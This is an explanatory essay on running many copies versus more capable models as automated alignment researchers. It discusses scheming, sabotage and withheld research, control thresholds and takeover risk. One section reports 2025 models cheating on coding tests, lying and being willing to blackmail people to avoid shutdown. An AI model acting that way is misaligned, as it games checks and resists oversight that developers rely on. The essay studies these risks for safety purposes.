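# Horizontal versus vertical scaling of automated alignment researchers

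## The two routes and the terms used to describe them

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. People did all of it until a few years ago, but AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and in some trials they also choose which ideas to test. To get more research from these systems, a developer can run more copies of a model it already has (horizontal scaling) or use a more capable model (vertical scaling).

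The choice between them raises three questions. How much does research speed up with more copies, and how much with a better model? Which route leaves people able to check the results? Why do most published plans choose many copies of a roughly human-level model, when a more capable one might do the work better?

### What an automated alignment researcher does

Much of an alignment researcher's daily work is similar to other machine-learning work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Leike, who then co-led the alignment effort at OpenAI, what an AI system would take over. Leike sorted the tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary engineering, which involves writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second is everything specific to alignment, from large questions (such as how to make progress on understanding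 a model's internal workings) to small ones (such as what to try next after finishing a paper). He expected the wider field to automate the engineering anyway, and saw the second group as the job of alignment teams.

The engineering has since gone largely as he expected. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude writes almost all of his colleagues' research code and does most of the reading of transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. Claude also carries out automated audits, in which one model puts another into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and a separate model scores the behaviour that follows.

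An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that goes further than an assistant of this kind by proposing, running and analysing alignment research with little human direction. Nine copies of Claude did this in the trial described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches an early stage of automation at which people set the targets and weigh the evidence on whether the next model is safe. At a later stage, the agents invent new research methods and measures and assemble more and more of the safety case themselves, while people act rather like a funding body reviewing the output of a grant.

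Plans for such researchers usually require a "human-level" system. The term is loose, because no model matches people equally well at every task. Leike told Filan to expect a system far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which would take over individual research tasks rather than replace whole researchers. Here, "human-level" means about as good as a competent human researcher at the relevant tasks, allowing for this unevenness. Some authors set a higher standard. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, aims for the level of top human experts, though he adds that the work does not need a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person.

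### Copies and capability

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the developer pays for it once. Anyone who holds the file can then load it onto more GPUs, the chips that models run on, and start another copy, which is a running instance with exactly the same weights. Each copy costs only the computing power it uses. A laboratory that wants a second human researcher of the same quality has to find and train one, but to get a second AI researcher, as Leike told Filan, you "buy more GPUs and then you have more AI".

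A developer that has just trained a large model may not need to buy more hardware to run many copies of it. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that whoever can afford the training run already owns the hardware for a huge number of copies. The computing needed to process one word or word-fragment grows in proportion to the size of the model. Under the scaling rule that the essay uses, so does the amount of text on which the developer should train it. Doubling the size of a model therefore roughly quadruples the computing needed for training but only doubles the computing needed to run one copy. To train the larger model in the same number of months, the developer needs four times the hardware, which can then run twice as many copies of the larger model as the old hardware could run of the smaller one.

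The terms "horizontal" and "vertical" come from computing. The owner of a website that has outgrown its server can add servers of the same kind (horizontal scaling) or replace the server with a more powerful machine (vertical scaling). Similarly, a developer who wants more research from automated researchers can run more copies of a model at a fixed level of ability (horizontal scaling) or use a more capable model (vertical scaling). The analogy is weaker for vertical scaling, because a bigger server runs the same program as before, while a more capable model has different weights and possibly different faults. Tests that gave the developer reason to trust the old model therefore do not automatically cover the new one.

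Writers on alignment seldom use the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" scaling, and instead talk about copies, instances or scale. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes OpenAI's Superalignment plan, which was to build a roughly human-level researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts". *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’* summarises the second step of a popular strategy as "Copy it loads of times". Bowkis and colleagues write of "multiple instances of Agent N".

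The distinction itself is more familiar in work on AI agents in general, where it has various names. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) separates "structure scaling", which includes running more agents in parallel, from "capability scaling", which includes changing the model underneath them. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), which describes a system for AI-run machine-learning research, uses "scale out" to mean having parallel researchers test competing hypotheses.

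A developer can combine the two routes. In the programme Bowkis and colleagues outline, many copies of one model work with human researchers to figure out how to align a somewhat more capable successor. If the evidence that the successor is safe is good enough, the developer deploys it, and copies of it join the workforce that prepares the next model. Each model in this sequence is a generation. The programme scales horizontally within a generation and vertically from one generation to the next. People disagree about how much work to get out of each generation before moving to the next, and how much more capable the next one should be.

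### Serial speed and longer thinking

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with the number of copies and their ability. The first, serial speed, is how fast one copy gets through steps that must happen in order, such as running an experiment, analysing it and then designing the follow-up. A thousand copies can run a thousand experiments in parallel, but they cannot finish a chain of ten experiments sooner if each depends on the last. A faster copy can, though it shortens only the time spent on the model's own work, not the time spent waiting for experiments to run. The essay on AGI armies accordingly covers both how many copies a developer could run and how fast each would go.

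*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, puts number and time into one formula. Its authors wanted to know whether a fixed budget of GPUs is better spent on more agents for less time or on fewer for longer. They model performance P, on a scale from 0 to 100, as

$$P(N,t) = 100 \cdot \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \cdot \log(\gamma t + 1) \cdot \log(\beta N + 1),$$

where N is the number of agents, t is the time on the clock, and α, β and γ are positive constants. With no agents or no time, g is zero and so is performance. The logarithms build in diminishing returns: once N is large, going from 500 agents to 1,000 adds about as much to g as going from 50 to 100 did. Ability has no symbol of its own, and a more capable model would have to enter through the constants. The formula also assumes that performance approaches 100 as the number of agents grows without limit. That is a convenient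 assumption for a benchmark on which the agents already make headway. It would be a bold one for alignment, since it amounts to saying that enough copies of any model will crack any problem.

The other quantity is longer thinking. A developer can let a single copy produce more intermediate reasoning before it answers, which raises the computing cost of each answer without changing the weights or the number of copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* lists this separately from delegating subtasks to other systems and from generating many solutions and picking one. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares "scale up" with "scale out" under one fixed budget, but its "scale up" means giving one agent a larger share of the computing on a task and explicitly excludes retraining the model. Its result therefore bears on longer thinking versus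 more copies, even though the terms resemble vertical and horizontal scaling. In practice, the boundary between longer thinking and vertical scaling is blurry, because a model that thinks for longer can often solve problems it would otherwise fail.

### One budget spent two ways

This invented example varies only the route. A developer has a fixed set of chips for 30 days and can run either 1,000 copies of a smaller model or 100 copies of a larger one that needs ten times as much compute per copy. Both models have the same serial speed, with each copy taking one day per attempt at a research project. On a routine project, the smaller model produces a sound result in 20% of attempts and the larger in 60%. On a hard project, the smaller model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the larger once in 20.

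| | 1,000 copies of the smaller model | 100 copies of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 30 days | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Sound results if all attempts are routine | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| Failed attempts among them | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Sound results if all attempts are hard | 3 | 150 |
| Typical wait for the first sound result on a hard project | about 10 days | 1 day |

On routine work, the many copies produce more than three times as much output, but they also leave twenty times as many failures for someone to weed out. On hard work they produce less than the alternative, though they still succeed about once every ten days, because they make 1,000 attempts a day with a one in 10,000 chance each. If the smaller model had no chance of succeeding on a project, adding copies wouldn't help. Neither approach can produce a result before the end of the first day, because going from 100 copies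 to 1,000 shortens the wait for a successful attempt but not the time each attempt takes.

The figures overstate how well the copies would do because they treat attempts as independent, whereas copies of one model share their weights and hence many of their blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give shared weights, data and training as a reason to expect AI researchers' errors to be more correlated than those of people. A thousand copies may therefore all fail in the same way, and the first success could take much longer than ten days. The same problem applies to the 100 copies of the larger model, although that model depends less on repeated attempts. The example also leaves out what it takes to train the larger model and judge it safe enough to use.

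### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Counting sound results, as in the table, requires knowing which ones are sound, and whether anyone knows depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms they take from a 2024 post by Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

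In one crisp alignment task, which Anthropic gave its nine copies, a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher looks for the training method that brings the stronger model closest to its full performance. The score is a single number, the performance gap recovered, which runs from 0 (no improvement on the teacher) to 1 (the whole gap recovered). Another crisp task is to train a model to score better on public tests for deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AARs this kind of work in a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

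One fuzzy task is judging how much the behaviour of a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about the next large model. The answer may be open to dispute even if the experiment is flawless. Leike's more everyday example, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is deciding whether an AI agent harmed a person during a long series of actions.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People recognise a picture of a bus at once, even though they find it difficult to define what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has many such tasks. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He is fairly hopeful about evaluating empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science, but less hopeful about conceptual research,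 where the main way to evaluate a claim is for people to think about it.

Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research is crisp. Leike concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025. But he argues that researchers have already found usable measures for several areas, and that taste-based decisions take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Bowkis and colleagues answer that tasks which look crisp are full of judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and those decisions affect the overall judgement of whether the model is safe. Their objection seems right for any work meant to support a claim about safety, but it is weaker where the aim is only to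 find a promising method that people will test again.

A developer's choice between the two routes affects how long the results take to review. If the projects in the example are crisp, a scoring program can sort 30,000 attempts as easily as 3,000. If they are fuzzy and a reviewer needs one hour for each attempt, reading the output of the 1,000 copies would take about 15 working years, compared with about a year and a half for the 100 copies. The larger model's attempts may take more than an hour each, however, because more capable agents can produce more elaborate experiments and arguments that are harder to follow.

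## Why published plans choose many human-level copies

Several of the plans for automating alignment research go back to an idea that Leike proposed in 2022, when he was at OpenAI. He argued that people may never fully solve the alignment problem by themselves, so they should pursue the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help them align its more capable successors. He called this a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

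The system would have to be more capable than the models of 2022, but it would not need to be smarter than the best human experts. Machines work faster than people and can try more ideas in parallel, and Leike thought the field was short of people rather than ideas. With automation, a developer could get more alignment research by buying computing power. The system would not have to be perfectly aligned either. It could work without access to the open internet, and it would be useful even if it withheld some of its knowledge, as long as it sometimes told researchers something helpful.

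OpenAI announced a team to build such a system, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. OpenAI's methods at the time relied on people to recognise good behaviour, which people could not do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. The company did not say why the first automated researcher should be only roughly human-level, but presumably it was so that people would still have some chance of supervising it, with other AI systems helping them evaluate its work. The team also planned to search the researcher for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and to deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether its tests would catch them.

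OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before the four years were up and in the same month that Leike and Sutskever left the company. Leike took the approach to Anthropic, and other writers have since developed it in more detail than OpenAI did.

### A less capable researcher can be good enough

Leike told Filan in 2023 that the goal was a useful automated researcher that OpenAI could scale up and, most importantly, trust with the work. He was not aiming for the most capable one the company could build.

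Making the system easier to trust may make it less capable. Leike expected to give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiments after a paper, and to have people judge each step. OpenAI had recently tried a similar approach in mathematics, and found that training a model on people's ratings of every step in a proof worked better than training it only on whether the final answer was right. Leike accepted that training the system on the outcomes of whole projects instead might make it more capable in the long run, but he did not think the difference mattered much.

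Researchers call a loss of this kind an alignment tax. A company that sells a chatbot has to keep this tax low, because customers will otherwise switch to a more capable rival. A higher tax is acceptable for an automated alignment researcher, because it only has to be useful to its developer, whose main alternative, hiring more people, does not scale nearly as well.

This is convincing as far as customers are concerned, but a developer with slow automated researchers still has to keep up with other AI developers. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar delay. If a developer trusts each system so little that it has several of them check every result, research slows down, just as it would with a weaker system. The developer can accept the delay only if it is far enough ahead of its rivals or can get them to slow down too. Redwood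 puts the chance that well-prepared AI systems could manage the risks with a lead of about a month at over 90%, though with a question mark after the figure. For a developer with no lead, the loss of ability could be serious.

### Reasons to be wary of a more capable model

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith gives a reason to accept less capable systems, which is that a system at the level of top human experts should be easier to align than a superintelligence. He argues that it is certainly no harder, so anyone who can build an aligned superintelligence can also build an aligned researcher of this kind. It may even be possible to build the researcher when humans could not build an aligned superintelligence without its help. He points out that in the rest of AI development, nobody expects human engineers to build a superintelligence without help from weaker AI systems.

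The argument is a reason not to jump straight to superintelligence, but it does not settle whether a developer should prefer many copies of a model that matches the best experts or fewer copies of one that is slightly better.

Redwood Research recommends handing over to AI systems that are only a little above the minimum ability the job requires. Its main worry is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. Redwood expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme. It also expects them to be harder to oversee on any given task, and so harder to train to do honest work on problems where nobody can check the answer. It argues that past some level, extra ability makes trustworthy work harder to get, and guesses that this level is not far above the minimum. Redwood calls this uncertain. If much more capable models did better safety work, the developer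 would have to weigh that gain against the greater risk of scheming, and Redwood doubts that anyone could estimate either well.

A less capable model can also do less harm. It would be less able to take power, and its developer would have a better chance of recovering if trusting it proved to be a mistake. The developer could also keep it under control during training, when bad aims might appear temporarily. If someone stole the model or tried to use it to seize power, the damage would be smaller. But Redwood thinks that any model good enough to take over safety research would already be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

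In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike emphasizes checking the work. He argues that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does because alignment research is their own field. Once models far surpass people, he argues, researchers would be trying to improve a score on a test that they could neither inspect nor fully trust. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

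Leike himself acknowledged to Filan that people may be able to read each result without being able to read all of them. The plan keeps the model near human level, which makes each result easier to check, but it also runs many copies, which produce more results than people can check.

His 2026 post suggests using the copies to deal with part of this problem. If the models have poor judgement about what is worth trying, they can try a great many things, filter the findings, and then repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Repetition would expose chance results but do little about an error of judgement that every copy shares, because copies of one model, as a reader commented on the post, lack the independent critics who correct mistakes in human science.

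### Speed as a reason for copies

Hiring is slow, and Carlsmith thinks alignment research may have to move fast. If AI systems take over capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, safety research will probably fall behind. This is a reason to automate safety research with either copies or a more capable model, since both would be faster than hiring. The advantage of copies is that they are available now. Large training runs usually take a few months, as Leike told Filan, and the developer can use the existing model in the meantime.

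A more capable model might still work faster once it arrived. Redwood Research imagines one that works 500 times as fast as people, compared with 20 times for a weaker model. It argues that the difference hardly matters, because people will first need at least a few months to make sure they can trust either one.

The time the faster model would save depends on how much work is left. Work that takes people one year would take the slower model 18 days and the faster one 18 hours, a saving of less than three weeks. For work that takes people ten years, the saving is nearly six months, which is no longer small compared with the preparation time. Redwood accepts that a more capable model could be the better choice if the weaker one needed a long, inefficient process of improvement, but considers this unlikely. The weaker model could also spend some time working out whether to hand over to a stronger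 one.

The plans combine these reasons differently:

| Plan | Easier to align | Less able to do harm | Easier to check | Faster than hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's 2022 proposal | Need not be fully aligned | Needs no open internet access | People can recognise good proposals, perhaps with AI help | Turns money into research |
| OpenAI | – | – | People cannot supervise much smarter systems | Scales with computing power |
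| *Can we safely automate alignment research* | No harder than aligning a superintelligence | – | – | People are slow and scarce |
| *Alignment is not solved* | Much easier than aligning a superintelligence | – | The work is in the researchers' own field | Automated engineering gets more done |
| Redwood Research | Less likely to scheme | Easier to control, less damaging if stolen | Easier to oversee on a given task | Weaker models are already fast enough |

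Only the last column gives a reason to run more copies. The other three give reasons to avoid a more capable model, and those reasons would apply equally to a developer that ran a single copy.

### When to move to the next generation

All of these plans eventually move beyond human-level models. OpenAI wanted to "iteratively align superintelligence", which *AISN 14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, interprets as a sequence of generations like the one Bowkis and colleagues outline. Leike told Filan that the first human-level researchers would start by working on the next version of themselves rather than on superintelligence.

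Leike's starting point makes these steps hard to avoid. In 2022 he allowed that a full solution might be beyond human researchers, in which case it may also be beyond any number of copies of a human-level model. In his 2026 post he covers the more hopeful case, where people could work out how to align a superintelligence and so a human-level automated researcher could too. Carlsmith considers the worst case, where human-level research is not enough even when it leads to somewhat more capable systems that continue the work. People would then have to give up on building superintelligence, at least until they found a way to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers.

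The plans therefore all scale horizontally within a generation and vertically between generations. They differ over when to move to the next generation and who should decide. Redwood Research would leave the decision to the first AI systems that the developer trusts with safety research. These systems think much faster than people, so they could give the question the equivalent of a long period of human thought.

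The most detailed timetable comes from the alignment roadmap of AI 2040, a project that lays out several plans for the arrival of very capable AI. According to the *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap is for a company that takes the risks seriously, is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors and is willing to slow down for several months. The company should keep training more capable models until one reaches a threshold called Min-H, the minimum ability for handoff. A model at this threshold is capable enough to automate both AI development and technical safety research, although it may need improvement in a few narrow skills and may not yet be aligned. The company should then stop raising general ability and spend most of its lead making the model trustworthy before handing over to it.

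If the company pauses later, it has better AI systems to help with safety work during the pause, but its systems become more dangerous in the meantime. Min-H is a compromise, and the roadmap has several exceptions to it. The company should consider pausing earlier if it is losing the ability to control its models, or if it is so far ahead that it has time to spare. Poor security is another reason to pause earlier, at least where rivals progress mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, because the leader then loses little of its advantage by slowing down.

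The company might go past Min-H without handing over if the models' ability, rather than people's understanding, were holding the research back. The roadmap considers this unlikely because people would probably have to hold a smarter model back until they understood its results well enough to be sure the results were correct, so the extra ability would be wasted. The same reasoning counts against adding copies. If researchers are already struggling to understand the output of 1,000 copies, another 1,000 will not help unless the new copies make the existing results easier to understand.

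A second threshold, Max-C, is the highest ability level at which the company can still control a model that may be working against it. A company that had given up on handing over might continue to this point and use the models to gain time or to improve human abilities.

The roadmap describes itself as a very rough draft and says that the most likely outcome of following it is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. It also predicts that real companies will do worse, by racing past the thresholds and then handing over too late because they want to keep people involved. Redwood Research's similarly grim *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a playbook for an imaginary developer whose only goal is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AI systems or people, and it accepts dangerous actions if they serve that goal.

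With more time, the same level of ability would allow a much safer plan. *AI 2040 Plan A* gives the world many years with roughly human-level AI systems, which many people could use to work on the hardest conceptual questions. The roadmap has to fit its pause into a lead of at most a year. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that developers will get even a slow, coordinated progression from weaker to stronger models. The essay expects ambiguous evidence, which would force people to choose between gambling on a superhuman system and blocking it without clear proof that it is unsafe.

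### Whether flaws grow or shrink between generations

A plan with many steps also has many chances to go wrong. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares OpenAI's plan to a game of telephone, in which a whispered message gets more garbled each time a player passes it on. If system A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, he expects flaws to carry over and get worse, because each system has to align one more capable than itself.

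Redwood Research hopes that a sufficiently aligned, wise and competent first system would make its successors better in all these respects, and that they would do the same for theirs. Redwood calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but thinks that building a first system good enough to start the process could be very hard.

A toy model shows how much depends on which of them is right. In this model, each generation multiplies the size of a flaw by the same factor *r*, so after *n* generations the flaw is *r*ⁿ times its original size. After ten generations, it is about six times its original size if *r* is 1.2, and about a tenth if *r* is 0.8. Running many copies for longer within each generation should help lower *r* if they produce sound research. Smaller steps in ability should also lower *r*, but they require more generations, so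 they help only if they lower it enough.

In reality, *r* would probably change from one generation to the next. A method that works while people can still read the research could fail once they can't, so ten successful generations would be poor evidence that the eleventh will succeed.

### Whether a human-level researcher is already dangerous

The first generation may be the hardest to get right. Mowshowitz argues that alignment is too broad a field for a developer to isolate from the rest of AI. A system that does alignment research as well as people do would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do most kinds of intellectual work, and it would be just as good at making AI more capable. The system's ability would also have to fall within a narrow range, because a system below human level would not be useful enough and one above it might be impossible to align, perhaps without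 anyone realising. Since AI systems are much better at some things than at others, Mowshowitz is not sure that there is such a thing as a human-level system.

Filan put a related problem to Leike. A good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, and an AI with all those abilities sounds dangerous. Filan also asked what would be left for such a system to solve if people already knew how to align it.

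Leike replied that this was an empirical question, because it is hard to know in which order abilities will appear as models grow. Developers can test for the dangerous ones separately by measuring how well a model can lie consistently, copy its own weights out of the company, or persuade an engineer to copy them. They can then compare the results with how much the model helps with alignment research.

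Leike also questioned whether an automated researcher needs long-term goals at all, since it can be very useful on short tasks that people combine into a larger project. Filan objected that even deciding what to do after an experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that the developer can describe the wider goal in the model's instructions but train the model by rewarding it only for suggesting a next step that people think is good. This seems plausible for a single task, but less so for a system that does nearly all the research, which is what Leike eventually wanted.

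Carlsmith thinks that an AI system capable of taking control from people would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, there should be a period before any loss of control when someone has a model that could do this research. Carlsmith does not claim that developers would succeed in getting the research from the model, because it might hold back or sabotage its work.

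Redwood Research is less sure about the order. It thinks AI systems could, though they probably won't, become able to take over before they can fully automate safety research, since a takeover may not require all the same skills. It also describes how the window could close altogether. Safety research sometimes has very little data to work with, so a model may need to learn from a few examples as well as a top human expert does. But a model that learned so efficiently, and could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman in most fields. The roadmap has a similar problem with Min-H. If models turn out to be comparatively bad at conceptual research, they may be able to speed up AI development enormously by the time they are good enough at it for handoff.

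Leike acknowledges that an automated alignment researcher could also speed up AI development. In 2022 he called this one of the main drawbacks of the approach, but expected machine-learning research to be automated anyway. He later argued to Filan that alignment would gain more if both fields benefited equally, because far fewer people work on alignment. That condition may well not hold, since a company decides how many copies to put on each kind of work and has commercial reasons to favour the kind that makes its products more capable.

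The models of 2025 provide some evidence for Leike's view that the question is empirical. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls how worried he was early that year, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were cheating on coding tests and lying. Some were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Later models did more of the research and also behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits. Fairly simple changes to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included the blackmail, to almost zero in those tests.

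So, at least up to that point, models became more useful for research without becoming worse behaved. But the scores came from imperfect tests judged by another model. Leike himself says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what the models produce. The results are weak evidence about models whose work people cannot follow, which are the models that worry Mowshowitz most.

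### Anthropic's current target

A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog said that models able to automate much of AI research could plausibly arrive within a couple of years. It predicted that, if people came to rely heavily on automated alignment research, these models would carry out the first autonomous projects on which safety really depended.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes his team's goal as a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. The required ability has hardly changed since 2022, but the required trust has increased. Researchers would now rely on the system over their own judgement, whereas before it only had to be helpful some of the time. This is a high standard for work that people are supposed to be able to check.

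Leike expects to reach human-level automated researchers through a series of small improvements to existing models, with safeguards that improve alongside them. His team would then have no obvious point at which to stop upgrading the model and run many copies of it. Anthropic's ordinary releases would keep replacing the model that does the research, on the company's product schedule unless someone decided to delay an upgrade.

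## Calculated gains in research speed from copies and from ability

The case for running many copies depends on how many a developer could run and how much research they would produce. Estimates are usually based on the chips a developer would own after training a model and a guess at how much text the model must produce to match a given amount of human research. These calculations show which assumptions the answer depends on, but they can't replace trials with real agents.

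### Counting the researchers on one training cluster

A 2023 estimate is based on a scenario in which a cautious developer is some months ahead of its rivals. Once its models become too dangerous to improve further, the developer stops training and uses all its chips for alignment work until its rivals catch up. By this estimate, the developer would get as much research from each month of its lead as 15,000 people could do in 15 months.

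The first input, from *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, is that the chips could produce at least 20 million tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. The figure is for a model that a developer trains for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Those chips could do about 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, and the estimate assumes that they run at half that rate. The scaling rule then gives a model with about 11 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the number of tokens per second is

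$$\frac{0.5 \times 10^{21}}{2 \times 1.1 \times 10^{13}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{7},$$

or 23 million.

The estimate then converts tokens into research by assuming that 100 tokens equal one researcher-second, the progress a person makes in a second of work. At that rate, the chips do 230,000 researcher-seconds of work every second. To separate the number of copies from their speed, the estimate assumes that ten copies working in parallel produce the 100 tokens, ten each. Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, so a group of ten does in one second what takes a person five. The group also works 24 hours a day, while a person works eight, so it does 15 months of human work in a calendar month.

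The number of such groups comes from a footnote with mismatched units. The footnote multiplies 0.01 researcher-seconds per token by 23 million tokens per second and gives the result as 6 × 10¹¹ tokens per second. The product is 230,000 researcher-seconds per second, which adds up to 6 × 10¹¹ researcher-seconds over 30 full days. The footnote then divides 6 × 10¹¹ by 15 and gives the result as 15,000 researchers, but the correct quotient is 40 billion.

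Dividing 230,000 by 15 does give the published figure. But the 15 already includes a factor of three for the longer working day, and the 230,000 does not. Carrying the eight-hour day through both gives

$$\frac{230{,}000 \times 3}{15} = 46{,}000.$$

Counting tokens gives the same answer, since each group of ten copies uses 500 tokens a second and 23 million divided by 500 is 46,000. A month of lead would then equal 690,000 months of human work, or 57,500 years, which is three times the published total.

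The weakest input is the conversion rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second, which the estimate's author admits to having more or less made up. If a researcher-second took 1,000 tokens, from 100 copies rather than ten, there would be only 4,600 AI researchers. The division into ten parallel streams is also a guess, which affects the number of researchers and their speed but not their total output. If a single copy had to produce all 100 tokens in sequence, the same chips would run 460,000 researchers, each working only 1.5 times as fast as a person, even with the longer working day.

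The rate also has to hold for models that the developer can use safely and, harder still, can be confident are safe. On the other hand, the developer could have much more hardware. A developer that used 1,000 times as much computing for training, and finished in four months instead of 12, would own enough chips to run about 100 times as many copies.

### What newer figures change

Figures from 2025 give some support to the made-up conversion rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That is between 28 and 280 tokens per researcher-second, a range that includes 100. Epoch also tried a conversion based on how fast people think, which it puts at 380 words a minute. This gives about eight tokens per researcher-second,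 which would make the AI workforce 12 times as large as a rate of 100 does.

The supply of tokens has also grown. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second, roughly ten times the 2023 estimate. If one second of a researcher's work takes 100 tokens, this is equivalent to 6.6 million people working eight-hour days. Epoch's own median, which combines its two conversions, is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

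Copies are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore run about 13 times as many equally capable copies each year as the year before.

Epoch's 7 million workers are equivalent to people only on tasks that current models can complete. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. Tokens cannot be converted into researcher-seconds at a fixed rate for such tasks, because even a thousand inadequate reports are not equivalent to an adequate one.

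Forecasts for later models are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. *How large of an army could you make* estimates a similar number of copies for 2050, each working at 100 times human speed, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects the chips used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed.

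| Estimate | AI researchers | Speed of each compared with a person | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate as published | 15,000 | 15 times | 225,000 |
| 2023 estimate with the eight-hour day carried through | 46,000 | 15 times | 690,000 |
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | – | – | 7 million |
| AI 2027 | 1 million | 50 times | 50 million |
| *How large of an army could you make*, for 2050 | 1 million | 100 times | 100 million |

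The last column is number multiplied by speed, which treats 50 people working for a year as equal to one person working for 50 years. This calculation also ignores anything the AI researchers have to wait for.

### The work that remains for people

AI researchers speed up only the part of the work that they can do. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect on the whole. Suppose AI systems take over a share *p* of the work, measured by the time it takes people, and do it *k* times as fast. The whole job then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of the original time, and the speed-up is

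$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

As *k* grows, *p*/*k* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Automating 99% of the work can therefore make research at most 100 times as fast.

| Share automated | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Running more copies, or faster ones, mainly raises *k*. A more capable model can also raise *p* by taking over tasks that people had to do. Which helps more depends on the developer's starting values of *p* and *k*. If 90% of the work is automated and *k* is 100, raising *k* tenfold increases the speed-up by less than 10%, while automating 99% of the work multiplies it by more than five. If 99.9% is automated and *k* is only 10, adding copies helps more.

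Leike told Filan that he wanted AI systems to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. He also hoped that they would do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week", so that alignment could keep up if AI progress suddenly became very fast. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* uses Amdahl's law to calculate what this would take. A thousand years is 52,000 weeks, so the AI systems would have to do about 99.998% of the work. At 99.9%, one person could achieve at most 1,000 weeks of work in a week, or about 19 years.

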